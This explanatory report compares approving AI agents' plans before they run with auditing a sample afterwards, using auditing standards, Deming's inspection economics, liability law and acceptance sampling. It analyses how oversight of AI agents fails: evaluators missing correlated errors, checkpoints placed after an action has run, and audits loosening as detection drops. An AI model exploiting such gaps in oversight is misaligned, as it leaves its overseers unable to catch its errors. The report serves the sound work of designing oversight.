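# Approving AI-generated plans before they run, or auditing a sample afterwards

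## What it means to check a plan before or after it runs

People who delegate work can read a proposal and decide whether to approve it, or they can let the work go ahead and check it later. Banks, hospitals, tax offices and software teams do both. AI agents are artificial intelligence systems that carry out actions such as changing a booking, editing a file or paying out money. They make the choice between these checks more important because they can propose actions much faster than anyone can read them.

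A *plan* here is an action or sequence of actions that an AI system has proposed in writing but not yet carried out. In *prior approval*, or ex ante approval, a reviewer checks every plan before it runs and can block it. In a *sampled audit*, or ex post audit, plans run immediately and a reviewer examines a chosen fraction of the completed actions. The reviewer in either case may be a person or another AI system. The comparison depends largely on whether the action can be undone, how soon an error is found, and how much harm a single action can do.

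Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that proposes 1,000 account actions a day, mostly refunds and a few permanent account deletions. If a person needs two minutes to read each plan, reading all of them takes about 33 hours, more than four people can do in a working day. Reading one in twenty takes an hour and forty minutes. The company can sometimes recover the money from a wrong refund, but it cannot restore a permanently deleted account.

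### Proposing, evaluating and executing

A reviewer can approve a plan in advance only if the system produces a readable plan before it acts. Designs known as *open agency* make this possible by splitting the work. Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, contrasts them with a single AI agent that forms its plans internally, possibly in a form nobody can interpret, and then acts on them. In his alternative, generative models (systems such as chatbots that produce varied outputs on request) propose several plans, other models critique them and help select one, and separate agents carry it out within a budget and a schedule. Monitoring of the results then guides revision. In Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans, and AI systems advise them on problems and trade-offs. He has large projects in mind, such as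 building a factory or developing a drug, but he also mentions travel planning, where the only action is making reservations, and the retailer's agent is closer to that.

Splitting the work between components exposes the plan, because one component has to pass it to another. Drexler thinks, with caveats, that people may often be able to read it too. He considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. He argues this from the system's design and offers no experiment. A readable plan can still leave out the fact that matters, such as that the customer has already had a refund.

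A related proposal shows that "approval before it runs" can refer to quite different objects. In December 2022 the researcher davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, separated building a model of the world from planning against that model, and both of these from acting in real time. Before deployment, stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and would decide by some collective procedure whether to go ahead. What they approve is a policy, a standing rule for choosing actions. The retailer's equivalent would be to approve the rule "refund any damaged item under $50" once and then let the refunds run unread, which is not prior approval in the sense defined above. (davidad has since marked the draft as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI.)

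Drexler also points out that his architecture separates roles and that one very capable model could in principle fill them all. That matters a good deal for how much an evaluator is worth. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the reason for software security, using a model from older work on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the proposing system produces a flaw in a given case, and t the chance that the evaluator would miss a flaw there. If the two err independently within each case, the share of cases in which a flaw gets through is

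escape rate = average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

The covariance is positive when both systems tend to go wrong in the same cases. Suppose half of the retailer's 1,000 daily cases are easy and half are hard. The agent writes bad plans in none of the easy cases and 2% of the hard ones, which makes 10 bad plans a day, or 1% overall. The evaluator would catch every bad plan in an easy case but misses 40% of those in hard cases, so its average miss rate across the two halves is 20%. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.2%, or 2 missed bad plans a day. The actual number is 4, because all the bad plans are in hard cases, where the evaluator misses 40% of them.

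Ghanem argues that models which share training data or ancestry will have a larger covariance. He cites measurements on pairs of generated programs and on models that judge other models, but calls the wider claim about a whole chain of AI builders, defenders and testers a hypothesis. The arithmetic holds whether or not that hypothesis is true. If a retailer tested its evaluator on flaws planted evenly across all cases, it would conclude that the evaluator catches 80% of errors, but the evaluator catches only 60% of the errors this agent makes.

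### Pre-audit and post-audit

Governments faced the same choice about public spending long before software agents existed. *The Lima Declaration* (1977) defines pre-audit as review of administrative or financial activities before the fact, and post-audit as audit after the fact. The members of INTOSAI, the international organisation of supreme audit institutions (the national bodies that audit government finances), adopted the declaration as a statement of principles, and INTOSAI still presents it as the Magna Carta of government auditing.

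The auditors say pre-audit can prevent damage, but creates "an excessive amount of work" and blurs responsibilities under public law. They say post-audit highlights the responsibility of those accountable, may lead to compensation for the damage, and may keep breaches from recurring. They list no disadvantage of post-audit, but their argument for pre-audit implies that post-audit comes too late to prevent the damage it finds.

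The complaint about responsibility needs more explanation than the one about workload. INTOSAI states elsewhere in the declaration that a government is fully and solely responsible for its acts and cannot absolve itself by pointing to audit findings, unless those findings have the force of a judgment. An auditor who had signed off every payment in advance would give officials that excuse, and would later have to audit payments that the audit office itself had cleared. The retailer has a similar problem. When a supervisor approves a wrong refund, the engineers who built the agent can blame the supervisor, who can reply that there were a couple of hundred other plans in the queue that day.

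INTOSAI's declaration calls effective pre-audit indispensable for the sound management of public funds, but allows bodies other than the supreme audit institution to carry it out. Each country's law and circumstances determine whether the supreme audit institution does any pre-audit, but every such institution must do post-audit. Public auditors thus treat the two as complements that different bodies can perform. They also expect to sample, since an audit "can rarely be all-inclusive", and they ask for a particularly exhaustive audit of public contracts and public works because of the sums involved.

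The declaration's list of strengths and weaknesses is based on a profession's considered judgement, not on measurements. The declaration is mostly about money, which a recipient can often repay, and INTOSAI requires repayment of misused subsidies. The expectation that losses can be compensated applies much better to the retailer's refunds than to the retailer's deletions.

### What a check can achieve

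A check can block a harm, undo it, deter or teach whoever caused it, or estimate how often it happens. People who argue about oversight often have different purposes in mind.

Prior approval mainly exists to block bad plans, and a sampled audit cannot block the action it examines because that action has already run. Approval takes reading time, and a reviewer who can stop bad plans will also stop some harmless ones. Each of these is a *false block*, such as when a customer who was owed a refund does not get it, or gets it late.

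Auditors can undo errors only after the plan has run, and only the errors they find. An auditor who finds a duplicate refund can reverse it or bill the customer. Duplicates outside the sample remain uncorrected unless the finding leads someone to look for them.

A small sample can have a large effect at that last step. An *error class* is a set of bad actions with a common cause, so finding one makes it possible to find and stop the others. If the agent refunds the delivery charge twice whenever an order arrives in two parcels, an auditor needs to notice this only once. An engineer can then correct the fault, search the log for earlier cases and reclaim the money. A separate effect is *deterrence*, a change in behaviour caused by the prospect of an audit. Customers who file false damage claims may stop if they expect someone to look. Experiments are needed to find out whether the prospect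 of an audit changes an AI agent's behaviour.

People can learn from prior approval too, provided someone collects the refusals and passes the reasons on to those who maintain the agent. But prior approval is a poor way of estimating error rates. The record of an approval queue identifies only the bad plans that reviewers recognised. The ones they missed look the same in the record as good plans, and false blocks also go uncounted because nobody sees what a blocked plan would have done. A random sample of completed actions avoids part of this problem because the auditor can look at outcomes, such as whether the parcel had arrived or whether the customer complained. INTOSAI asks for samples large enough to judge the quality and regularity of financial management as a whole, which requires an estimate.

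### Timing and coverage are separate choices

In this report, prior approval means checking every plan before it runs, and a sampled audit means checking some of the plans afterwards. An organisation can also check a sample beforehand or every plan afterwards, so there are four possible arrangements.

| | Every item | A sample |
|---|---|---|
| Before it takes effect | A pharmacist checks each prescription before handing over the medicine | A customs officer opens some suitcases before travellers leave the hall |
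| After it has taken effect | A cardholder reads every line of the monthly statement | A tax office examines some of last year's returns |

American rules on federal payments have long separated the choice of when to check from the choice of how many payments to check. The General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office) audits federal spending. Its guidance required officials to examine vouchers, the documents that support a payment, before certifying and paying them. But GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) notes an exception for vouchers up to $2,500, for which officials could examine only a statistical sample before payment. For certain fuel purchases by the Defense Department, GAO considered a process in which officers authorised payment first and later verified receipt for a statistical sample of invoices. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While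 Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) lists payment before verification, called "fast pay", as one option and fast pay with sampling as another.

GAO attached conditions to the combination. *Validation After Payment on a Sampling Basis*, which concerns a plan by the federal housing department, lists them: scrutiny in proportion to the risk, sampling of all invoices under $2,500 that do not get a complete examination, monitoring to keep the risk within tolerable limits, and a continuing relationship with the vendor that keeps the risk of loss small. The vendor condition makes sense because a department that expects another invoice can deduct an overpayment from it. The $2,500 ceiling limits how much the department can lose on any one unexamined invoice.

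The retailer can mix arrangements in the same way, by having a person approve every deletion but letting refunds run and auditing a sample of them. Ghanem's framework for security work makes a similar division. At one level, a person approves each action. At the next, the machine acts freely inside an "envelope" of reversible actions with limited consequences, which an accountable person has defined in advance. A supervisor can halt the machine at any moment and audits a sample of its actions later. Ghanem names reversibility as the most important criterion for choosing a level. He also predicts that at high volume the second level will catch more errors than approval of each action, but he presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly. Even if he is right, the improvement could not be attributed to the audit alone, because the envelope and the power to halt operate before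 and during the action.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a checkpoint comes too late to count as consent if it appears after a payment, a sent message or a changed record. In their coding example, developers usually review an agent's changes before merging them into the main program, but if the agent's tests have already called an outside service, part of the plan has run unreviewed. For retail and airline agents, Shi and DiFranzo place the decisive check immediately before the purchase, cancellation or refund. They want the reviewer to see the exact order, price and restrictions, because a bare "shall I proceed?" may leave out too much.

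Published descriptions of agents seldom make clear where checkpoints are placed. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, documentation pages and similar sources, and could clearly identify the tools an agent acts through in 40 sources but the placement of a checkpoint in only 6. They chose the sources for their detail, and one person did the main coding. Agents may also have controls that the sources don't disclose, so the count is evidence about documentation rather than practice.

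### The quantities in the comparison

A few symbols keep the later arguments short.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | bad-plan rate | share of proposed plans that would do harm if carried out |
| H | harm | average loss when a bad plan runs |
| M | maximum harm | largest loss that a single action could cause |
| q | sampling fraction | share of completed actions that the audit examines |
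| s1 | detection rate in prior approval | chance that a reviewer who looks at a bad plan recognises it before it runs |
| s2 | detection rate in audit | chance that a reviewer who looks at a bad plan recognises it after it has run |
| r | recoverable share | part of the harm that someone can still undo or make good when the audit finds it |
| L | detection lag | time between an action and the moment an audit finding on it leads to a response |

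In the retailer's case above, p is 1%, or 10 bad plans a day, and s1 is 60%, so prior approval stops 6 of them and lets 4 run. If the retailer instead audits 5% of actions (q), and its auditors are as good as its approvers at recognising a bad action, s2 is also 60%. All 10 bad plans then run, and the audit finds 10 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.3 of them a day, or about two a week.

The audit catches a twentieth of the errors that prior approval catches and takes a twentieth of the reading. Both methods find errors at the same rate per plan read, so the comparison depends on how much each finding is worth. Stopping a bad refund in advance saves all of H. Finding it later saves the fraction r, plus whatever the retailer gains from deterrence and from fixing other errors of the same class, minus the harm that accumulates during L. For a wrongly deleted account, r is close to zero, and the finding can help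 only the customers whose accounts the agent has not yet deleted.

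## Theory: the costs of approving everything and of auditing a sample

Manufacturers have long faced a similar choice about the parts that suppliers deliver. A factory can test each part on arrival, or build the parts into its products untested and repair the products that fail. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming (1989) argued in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, that under fairly common conditions the cheapest policy is to test every part or none of them.

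### Deming's all-or-none rule

Suppose that testing a part costs k1, and that a bad part which gets into a product adds k2 in dismantling, repair and retesting. A share p of the parts are bad, and replacing a bad part costs k whenever the factory finds it. The average costs per part are then

test everything: k1 + pk

test nothing: p(k2 + k)

The replacement cost pk appears in both lines and cancels, so the comparison is between k1 and p × k2. Testing everything is cheaper than testing nothing if p is greater than k1/k2, and more expensive if p is smaller.

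Every part a factory makes is equally likely to be bad, so if one test is worth its price, all of them are. Testing a random half of the parts costs the average of testing all of them and testing none, which can't be lower than the cheaper of those two options. Testing any other fraction can't cost less either.

Deming describes a television maker that tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30, so testing them all would have saved money only if more than 1 in 100 were bad. The actual rate was about 1.5 in 10,000, and the unnecessary tests cost the company almost $18 on a set with 60 circuits, nearly a tenth of the cost of making it. In another example, a bank pays 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct an error later, so checking every transaction saves money if more than 1 in 2,000 contain errors. The bank's error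 rate is at least 1 in 1,000, so Deming advises it to check them all.

The bank calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error, but Deming says that checkers in service firms may find only half of them, or two-thirds at best. A check that catches half the errors is worth half as much as one that catches them all, so the figure to compare with k1/k2 is p × s1, where s1 is the detection rate. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a detection rate of 50%, the bank exactly breaks even.

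The length of a plan also matters, because each step can fail. Deming gives the example of a car boot with 70 welded seams. If the welder fails on one seam in 2,100, about one boot in 30 leaks. Similarly, a company might be right to let an agent's single refunds run without reading them first, but wrong to do the same with its 70-step plans, even if the error rates per step are equal.

### When a sample is worth taking

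Deming warns against testing nothing when the error rate is unknown. Before it stops testing, the factory needs records showing that the error rate is below break-even even in its worst deliveries, or that the process is stable and its average error rate is below break-even. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a practitioners' guide to the rule, therefore advises companies to keep measuring p by inspecting enough material to know that the supplier's process is still stable.

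A sample doesn't help in deciding what to do with the rest of a delivery if the process is stable. When each part independently has the same known chance of being bad, finding three bad parts in a sample doesn't change the chance that an untested part is bad. A sample does help when quality varies between deliveries, because a bad sample then suggests that the rest of the delivery is bad too.

For deliveries of unpredictable quality, Deming recommends rules that Joyce Orsini developed in a 1982 dissertation. If a failure costs at least 1,000 times as much as a test, the factory tests everything. If it costs less than ten times as much, the factory tests nothing. In between, it tests 200 parts, and tests the rest of the delivery only if it finds a bad one. If a review costs $5, the sampling rule would apply to failures costing between $50 and $5,000. But the factory can test the rest of a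 delivery before using it. A retailer that audits refunds has already paid them all, so finding a bad one in the sample is too late to stop the others.

Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology in manufacturing, analysed several factory cases and reported that testing every item had saved money where Deming's rule called for it. He also pointed out that the rule assumes that the process is monitored continuously and that no batch made while it was out of control reaches the inspector. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop testing. In several of Papadakis's cases, the process had still not improved enough after a long time, and testing every item remained necessary indefinitely.

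Sampling is therefore worth doing when p is unknown or unstable, or when the audit itself changes it. An audit of refunds can lower p by exposing types of error and deterring them, whereas testing a circuit doesn't improve the next one. An agent's p could also shift without warning when the company installs a new model or starts selling a new kind of product.

### The cost per plan

Deming assumes that a final test catches every faulty product before it leaves the plant. Once a fault reaches a customer, he says, nobody can estimate the lost business, which may be enormous. AI agents often act directly on customers, so a comparison of approval and auditing has to allow for harm that goes unnoticed or can't be repaired. The model below is illustrative and uses invented prices.

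Let c be the cost of reviewing one plan, d the cost of the delay while the plan waits, w the share of harmless plans that prior approval blocks, and B the cost of each false block. The other symbols are those of the previous section. The expected costs per plan are

prior approval: c + d + (1 − p)wB + p(1 − s1)H

sampled audit: qc + pH(1 − q × s2 × r)

Under prior approval the company pays for review and delay on every plan, for false blocks among the harmless ones, and for the harm from bad plans that reviewers miss. Under a sampled audit it reviews only the fraction q. It bears the harm from all bad plans, less the part that auditors find and recover. Setting the two costs equal and solving for H gives the harm above which approval is cheaper:

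H* = [c(1 − q) + d + (1 − p)wB] / [p(s1 − q × s2 × r)]

In this example, reviewing a plan costs $5 and the delay costs another $2. The false-block rate is 2%, each false block costs $10, and one plan in a hundred is bad. The audit covers 5% of actions, its reviewers recognise 90% of the bad ones they see, and the company can recover 95% of the harm from those they recognise. Before counting any harm, approval costs about $7.20 a plan and the audit costs 25 cents. The difference is $6.95 a plan, or $695 for each bad plan.

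Approval is worth $695 only if it prevents at least $695 more harm per bad plan than the audit recovers. The audit recovers 5% × 90% × 95%, or about 4.3%, of the harm H from a bad plan. If approvers catch 90% of bad plans, their advantage over the audit is 85.7% of H, so approval is cheaper when H exceeds about $810. If they catch only 13.6%, the rate in one of the controlled tests described later, their advantage is 9.3% of H, and H must exceed about $7,450. If they caught less than 4.3%, approval would never be cheaper, however large H was.

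| Change to the example | Threshold if approvers catch 90% | Threshold if approvers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $810 | $7,450 |
| One bad plan in 1,000 instead of one in 100 | $8,110 | $74,500 |
| No harm can be recovered (r = 0) | $770 | $5,110 |
| Automated review at 10 cents, with no delay | $34 | $314 |

Recoverability makes little difference here when approvers are good, because a 5% audit recovers little anyway. It would matter more if the company read more of its log or if customers reported errors. The cost of review has a much bigger effect. With an automated reviewer, false blocks make up about two-thirds of the extra cost of approval.

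Deming describes how a factory can run a cheap test on every part and the full test only on parts that fail the cheap one. In his example the full test costs $1.20, the cheap one costs 10 cents, and 40% of parts fail the cheap test, so the combination saves 62 cents a part, about half the cost of running the full test on everything. The retailer in the earlier example could similarly let an AI evaluator pass most plans and send the rest to a person. However, Deming requires the cheap test to be set so that it passes no bad parts, and the retailer's evaluator passed 40% of the agent's bad plans.

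The small audit can also cost the retailer more than having no audit. Suppose each of the retailer's ten bad plans a day is a wrong refund costing $50, for a total of $500. The audit costs $250 and recovers about $21 of that.

How the retailer uses each finding could justify the audit. The audit finds 0.45 bad refunds a day on average, so each finding has to be worth about $556 to cover the cost. The retailer gets $47.50 of that back from the refund itself, and the remaining $508 or so has to come from preventing or fully recovering about ten more bad refunds per finding. That is plausible for a large error class, such as the two-parcel refunds, but implausible if each error has its own cause.

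Deming's all-or-nothing rule also applies here if the audit's only benefit is recovery. Each extra review costs $5 and recovers 0.855% of H on average, so the retailer should audit nothing when H is below about $585 and everything when H is above it. If approvers catch 90% of bad actions, reviewing every action afterwards would cost less than prior approval until H reaches about $4,900, because the retailer avoids the costs of delay and false blocks. This comparison assumes that the retailer can recover 95% of the harm, so it does not apply to deletions.

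### Rules before the harm and liability after it

So far p has been fixed, but a company can lower it by testing its agent for longer or restricting what the agent may do. How much the company spends on this depends partly on who pays for the harm. Legal economists have studied that incentive by comparing safety regulation, which sets requirements before anyone acts, with liability, which makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards.

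Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identified four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation is better. One is whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk. Liability has an advantage where the parties know more, since it leaves them to decide how much care to take. Two others are whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm and whether anyone would sue. If either answer is no, the injurer has too little reason to be careful, which favours regulation. The fourth is administrative cost. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson mention that for tree-felling, the threat of a lawsuit costs less than a permit system, while for air pollution, regulation costs less than letting every victim sue.

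Suppose a firm could cause $10 million of harm but has only $1 million to pay for it, and expects victims to sue half the time. It then expects to pay $500,000 on average for an accident, a twentieth of the harm, so it will take only the precautions worth taking against a $500,000 loss.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modelled firms that know how much harm they could do and a regulator that knows only how that harm is distributed across firms. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard is right for a firm posing the average risk, too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm adjust its precautions to its own risk, but the incentive is too weak if the firm may escape a suit or lack the money to pay for the harm.

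Shavell finds that using both regulation and liability is generally best. Firms that pose little risk just meet the standard, while those that pose more take extra care because they fear having to pay. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability. But if firms would certainly be sued and could pay in full, liability alone gives the best result. If the threat of liability is very weak, no firm does more than the standard requires, so adding liability achieves nothing.

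In an extension, the regulator knows more than the firms about the size of the harm. A firm that underestimates the harm will take too little care, even if it expects to pay for all of it. The regulator can correct this by raising the standard.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out that Shavell's case for joint use disappears if injurers always face suit and can always pay. They found another reason for joint use under negligence law, which makes a firm pay only if its care fell short of a legal standard. The firm has to choose its precautions before it knows exactly what standard the court will apply.

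This uncertainty can lead a firm to take too little care or too much. Suppose a firm is taking the socially best amount of care, so that spending another dollar on precaution would reduce expected accident costs by a dollar. If the firm has a 50% chance of losing in court, that reduction saves it only 50 cents on average, which is a reason to spend less. But the extra care also makes the court less likely to find the firm negligent. If expected accident costs are $100 and the chance of losing falls by one percentage point, the firm saves another dollar, for a total of $1.50, and will take too much care. If the chance falls by only a tenth of a point, the total is 60 cents, and the firm will take too little.

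The second case is more likely when the legal standard is very uncertain, because a little extra care then hardly changes the chance of losing. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. They show that a safety standard set in advance can correct such inefficiencies. Like Shavell, they conclude that it should be lower than a standard used alone. They also note that safety standards and liability were already often used together. Drug makers, for example, had to test a medicine before it was licensed and remained liable for injuries after they sold it.

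Errors by courts may also discourage useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms whose activity would benefit society more than themselves, such as a company deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. A company with a safe design may stay out of the market for fear that a court will wrongly find it negligent. A regulator can reduce that fear by certifying the design in advance. If the regulator never passes an unsafe design, certification should remove liability completely. If the regulator makes mistakes, and unsafe plants built without precautions would do more harm than good, some liability should remain. This bears on the auditors' worry about officials who hide behind an approval, because approval from someone who misses many bad plans is a weak reason to excuse anyone.

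### Which conditions carry over to a company's AI agent

These papers are about firms and accidents, and none discusses AI agents, so what follows is an inference from them. Prior approval of each plan is also narrower than a safety standard, and an audit is only one way a company might come to pay for harm.

An agent owns nothing and pays no damages, so the incentive acts on the company and depends on the company's ability to pay. A retailer can cover wrong refunds, but a small firm whose agent moves clients' money might not be able to cover a single large mistake, so Shavell's argument for requirements in advance applies fully to it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer object that governments often regulate large corporations, which have plenty of money and insurance, so inability to pay can't explain all regulation. But even a large company can run out of money if its agent does enough harm.

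Knowledge is more divided than in Shavell's basic model. The company sees its agent's logs and complaints, which an outside regulator normally does not, and this favours leaving the details to the company. But the developer of the underlying model may know of a fault that has already appeared at other customers. That resembles Shavell's extension, with the developer, or a regulator that collects incident reports, as the better-informed party.

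The chance of escape also applies here, and a company can partly control it. Logs make it easier to trace a bad action to the agent than to trace pollution to a factory. But customers who never notice an error won't complain, and in the example above an audit of 5% leaves 95.5% of bad actions undiscovered. Administrative cost applies most directly. The company pays to approve every plan, but it pays for claims only when something has gone wrong and someone has noticed.

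Shavell's assumption that a regulator must apply a single standard because it cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones fits the retailer badly. The retailer can usually see whether a plan contains a refund or a deletion before the plan runs. That makes the earlier split between deletions and refunds possible, and $50 refunds are far below the thresholds for human review. For the split to work, the software must prevent a plan labelled as a refund from also deleting an account.

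## Theory: what a sample of past actions can show

After separating refunds from deletions, the retailer still has to find out how often each goes wrong, because the thresholds in the previous section depend on that rate, p. Auditors can estimate p from a random sample of completed actions, but they need a very large sample when bad actions are rare.

### When the sample is clean

Suppose auditors examine n randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all actions is bad, each sampled action has a chance of 1 − p of being good, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n. The usual bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

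(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report series of more than 30 patients without complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular injury cannot rule out an injury rate of 3%.

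The rule assumes that auditors recognise every bad action they see. If they recognise only a share s2 of them, the chance that a sampled action is bad and the auditor notices is p × s2, and the bound rises to 3/(n × s2). The table uses the two lower detection rates from earlier.

| Rate to rule out | Sample needed if auditors recognise every bad action | If they recognise 60% | If they recognise 13.6% |
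|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 22,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 5 million | 22 million |

The retailer audits 50 actions a day, so with perfect auditors it could rule out a rate of 1% in six days and a rate of 0.1% in two months. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 164 years, because it requires auditing 3 million actions. Even if the auditors read every action, this would take more than eight years, because the agent would need that long to take 3 million actions. For permanent deletions, a rate of one in a thousand may already be too high, and the retailer makes only a few deletions a day to sample from.

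The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, using the 95% upper limit to be cautious may lead to worse decisions later. For example, after 300 clean actions the retailer might set p at 1%, which makes prior approval cheaper for any harm above $810. If the true rate is 0.1%, the threshold is $8,110, and the retailer would pay for prior approval of many plans that would be cheaper to audit. The paper recommends combining the sample with other evidence, such as test results for the same agent, and using the whole range of plausible rates in the decision.

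### Acceptance sampling

Factories needed a rule for samples that contain a few bad items. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how a buyer could decide, at the lowest inspection cost, whether to accept a delivery. The inspector draws n items at random from a *lot*, a batch made under uniform conditions, and accepts the lot if the sample contains at most c bad items, where c is the *acceptance number*.

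The *operating-characteristic curve* of a sampling plan gives the chance of accepting a lot for each possible share of bad items in it. Buyers and sellers usually agree on two points on the curve. *Producer's risk* is the chance that the inspector rejects a lot of agreed acceptable quality. *Consumer's risk* is the chance that the inspector accepts a lot bad enough that the buyer wants to refuse it. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives 5% as the standard value for producer's risk and 10% for consumer's risk.

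Under one plan in the chapter, an inspector samples 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if no more than three are bad. If 1% of the lot is bad, the sample contains 1.3 bad items on average and the lot passes 96.6% of the time, so the producer's risk is 3.4%. If 5% is bad, the sample contains 6.7 bad items on average and the lot passes 7.8% of the time, which is the consumer's risk. Lots with 2.5% bad items pass a little more than half the time.

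The inspector samples parts before anyone uses them. The retailer could do the same by holding each day's 1,000 refunds until the evening, reading 134 of them in about four and a half hours, and paying the batch if no more than three are wrong. On an ordinary day, with ten bad refunds, the batch would almost certainly pass, and the retailer would pay eight or nine of the ten. On a day with 50 bad refunds, the retailer would hold the batch 92% of the time and could then read the remaining refunds. Lot sampling therefore protects the retailer against bad days much better than against individual bad plans.

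These figures again assume that reviewers recognize every bad refund they read. If they notice only 60%, a batch with 50 bad refunds passes about 42% of the time instead of 8%. Some inspection standards account for missed defects. *ISPM 31* (2008), the IPPC's international standard for sampling shipments of plants and plant products, includes the "efficacy of detection" among the quantities that determine a sampling plan.

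Dodge and Romig also published tables for *rectification* plans, in which inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the bad ones. These plans cap the average share of bad items that leave inspection, because good lots contain few bad items and inspectors clean up most of the bad lots. Engineers call this cap the *average outgoing quality limit*. If inspectors sample 50 items from each lot of 2,000 and accept the lot when the sample has at most two bad items, the limit is about 2.7%, however bad the incoming lots are.

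### From single plans to military standards

During the Second World War the American military used sampling schemes to accept munitions without inspecting every one. These schemes developed into MIL-STD-105, which buyers inside and outside government used worldwide. The last version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), adjusts the strictness of inspection to the supplier's record. Inspectors switch from normal to tightened inspection when they reject two of five or fewer consecutive lots, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. After ten accepted lots they may take smaller samples, if the samples contained few enough defects and production is steady. After rejecting five lots under tightened inspection, they stop accepting the product by sampling until the supplier has corrected the cause.

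A company could use the same rules to give an AI agent more or less freedom, but the Department of Defense wrote them for a stable production process and acceptable defect rates of 0.01% or more. It calls them unsuitable where the required rate is a few defects per million. The military product specification *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)* requires inspectors to check every item for defects that could make it hazardous and only a sample for other defects, much like a retailer that approves every deletion and audits a sample of refunds.

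Accepting lots whose samples contained bad items also became unpopular. According to Liuzza and Pap's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*, the department ordered the removal of acceptable defect levels from all its specifications in 1986 and required a defect-free sample for outright acceptance. That rule needs smaller samples but rejects more good lots. In a lot of 1,000, requiring a clean sample of 50 gives about the same consumer's risk, around 7%, as allowing three bad items in a sample of 134. But with the smaller sample, inspectors would reject about 40% of lots with 1% bad items, compared with 3.4% with the larger one. A company that withdrew its agent's freedom after any error in a small sample would often do so even though the agent's error rate had not changed.

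The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996) went further and encouraged suppliers to submit plans for preventing defects as an alternative to prescribed sampling. Civilian standards still include acceptance sampling. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a procedure for skipping inspection of randomly chosen lots from suppliers with consistently good quality. It applies to a series of lots from one producer using one production process, and inspectors must treat each process separately. For an AI agent, a new underlying model is arguably a new process, so the agent would have to show consistently good quality again before its inspection could be reduced.

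### Dodge's continuous plan

An agent produces a stream of plans with no natural lots. Dodge published a method for streams in 1943, CSP-1 (continuous sampling plan 1), which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out in two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction q, chosen without bias. As soon as an inspected item is bad, return to step 1.

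Inspectors replace or repair the bad items they find. If each item independently has the same chance p of being bad, the average length of each step is

full inspection: u = [1 − (1 − p)^i] / [p(1 − p)^i]

sampling: v = 1/(qp)

Inspectors examine all u items in the first step and a fraction q of the v items in the second, so over a full cycle the average fraction inspected is

F = (u + qv)/(u + v) = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^i]

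If 1% of items are defective (p = 1%), the chance of 100 good items in a row (i = 100) is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. When inspectors read 5% of items during sampling (q = 5%), the overall share they read is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.366), or 12.6%. On average, full inspection lasts 173 items and sampling lasts 2,000, of which inspectors read 100, so they read 273 items out of every 2,173.

The table shows what happens to that plan as quality changes.

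| Share of items bad on arrival | Average fraction inspected | Share of items bad after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% |

When 1% of items are bad, inspectors read two and a half times as much as with a fixed 5% sample, yet seven-eighths of the bad items still get through. The benefit appears when quality gets worse. When 5% are bad, inspectors check nearly everything, because they almost never see 100 good items in a row. The bad items that get through peak at 1.5% of all items, when about 2.5% of incoming items are bad.

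For the retailer, step 1 would be prior approval and step 2 a sampled audit. Reviewers would read about 126 plans a day and go back to prior approval of every plan roughly every other day. The share of bad plans that run would be 0.92% rather than 0.87%, because any bad action an auditor finds in step 2 has already run.

Under this rule, when reviewers miss bad plans, they also make the run of good ones look longer, so the company relaxes its checks sooner. If reviewers recognise 60% of bad plans in both steps, the fraction of plans they read falls from 12.6% to 8.8%, and they catch only 5.3% of the bad plans.

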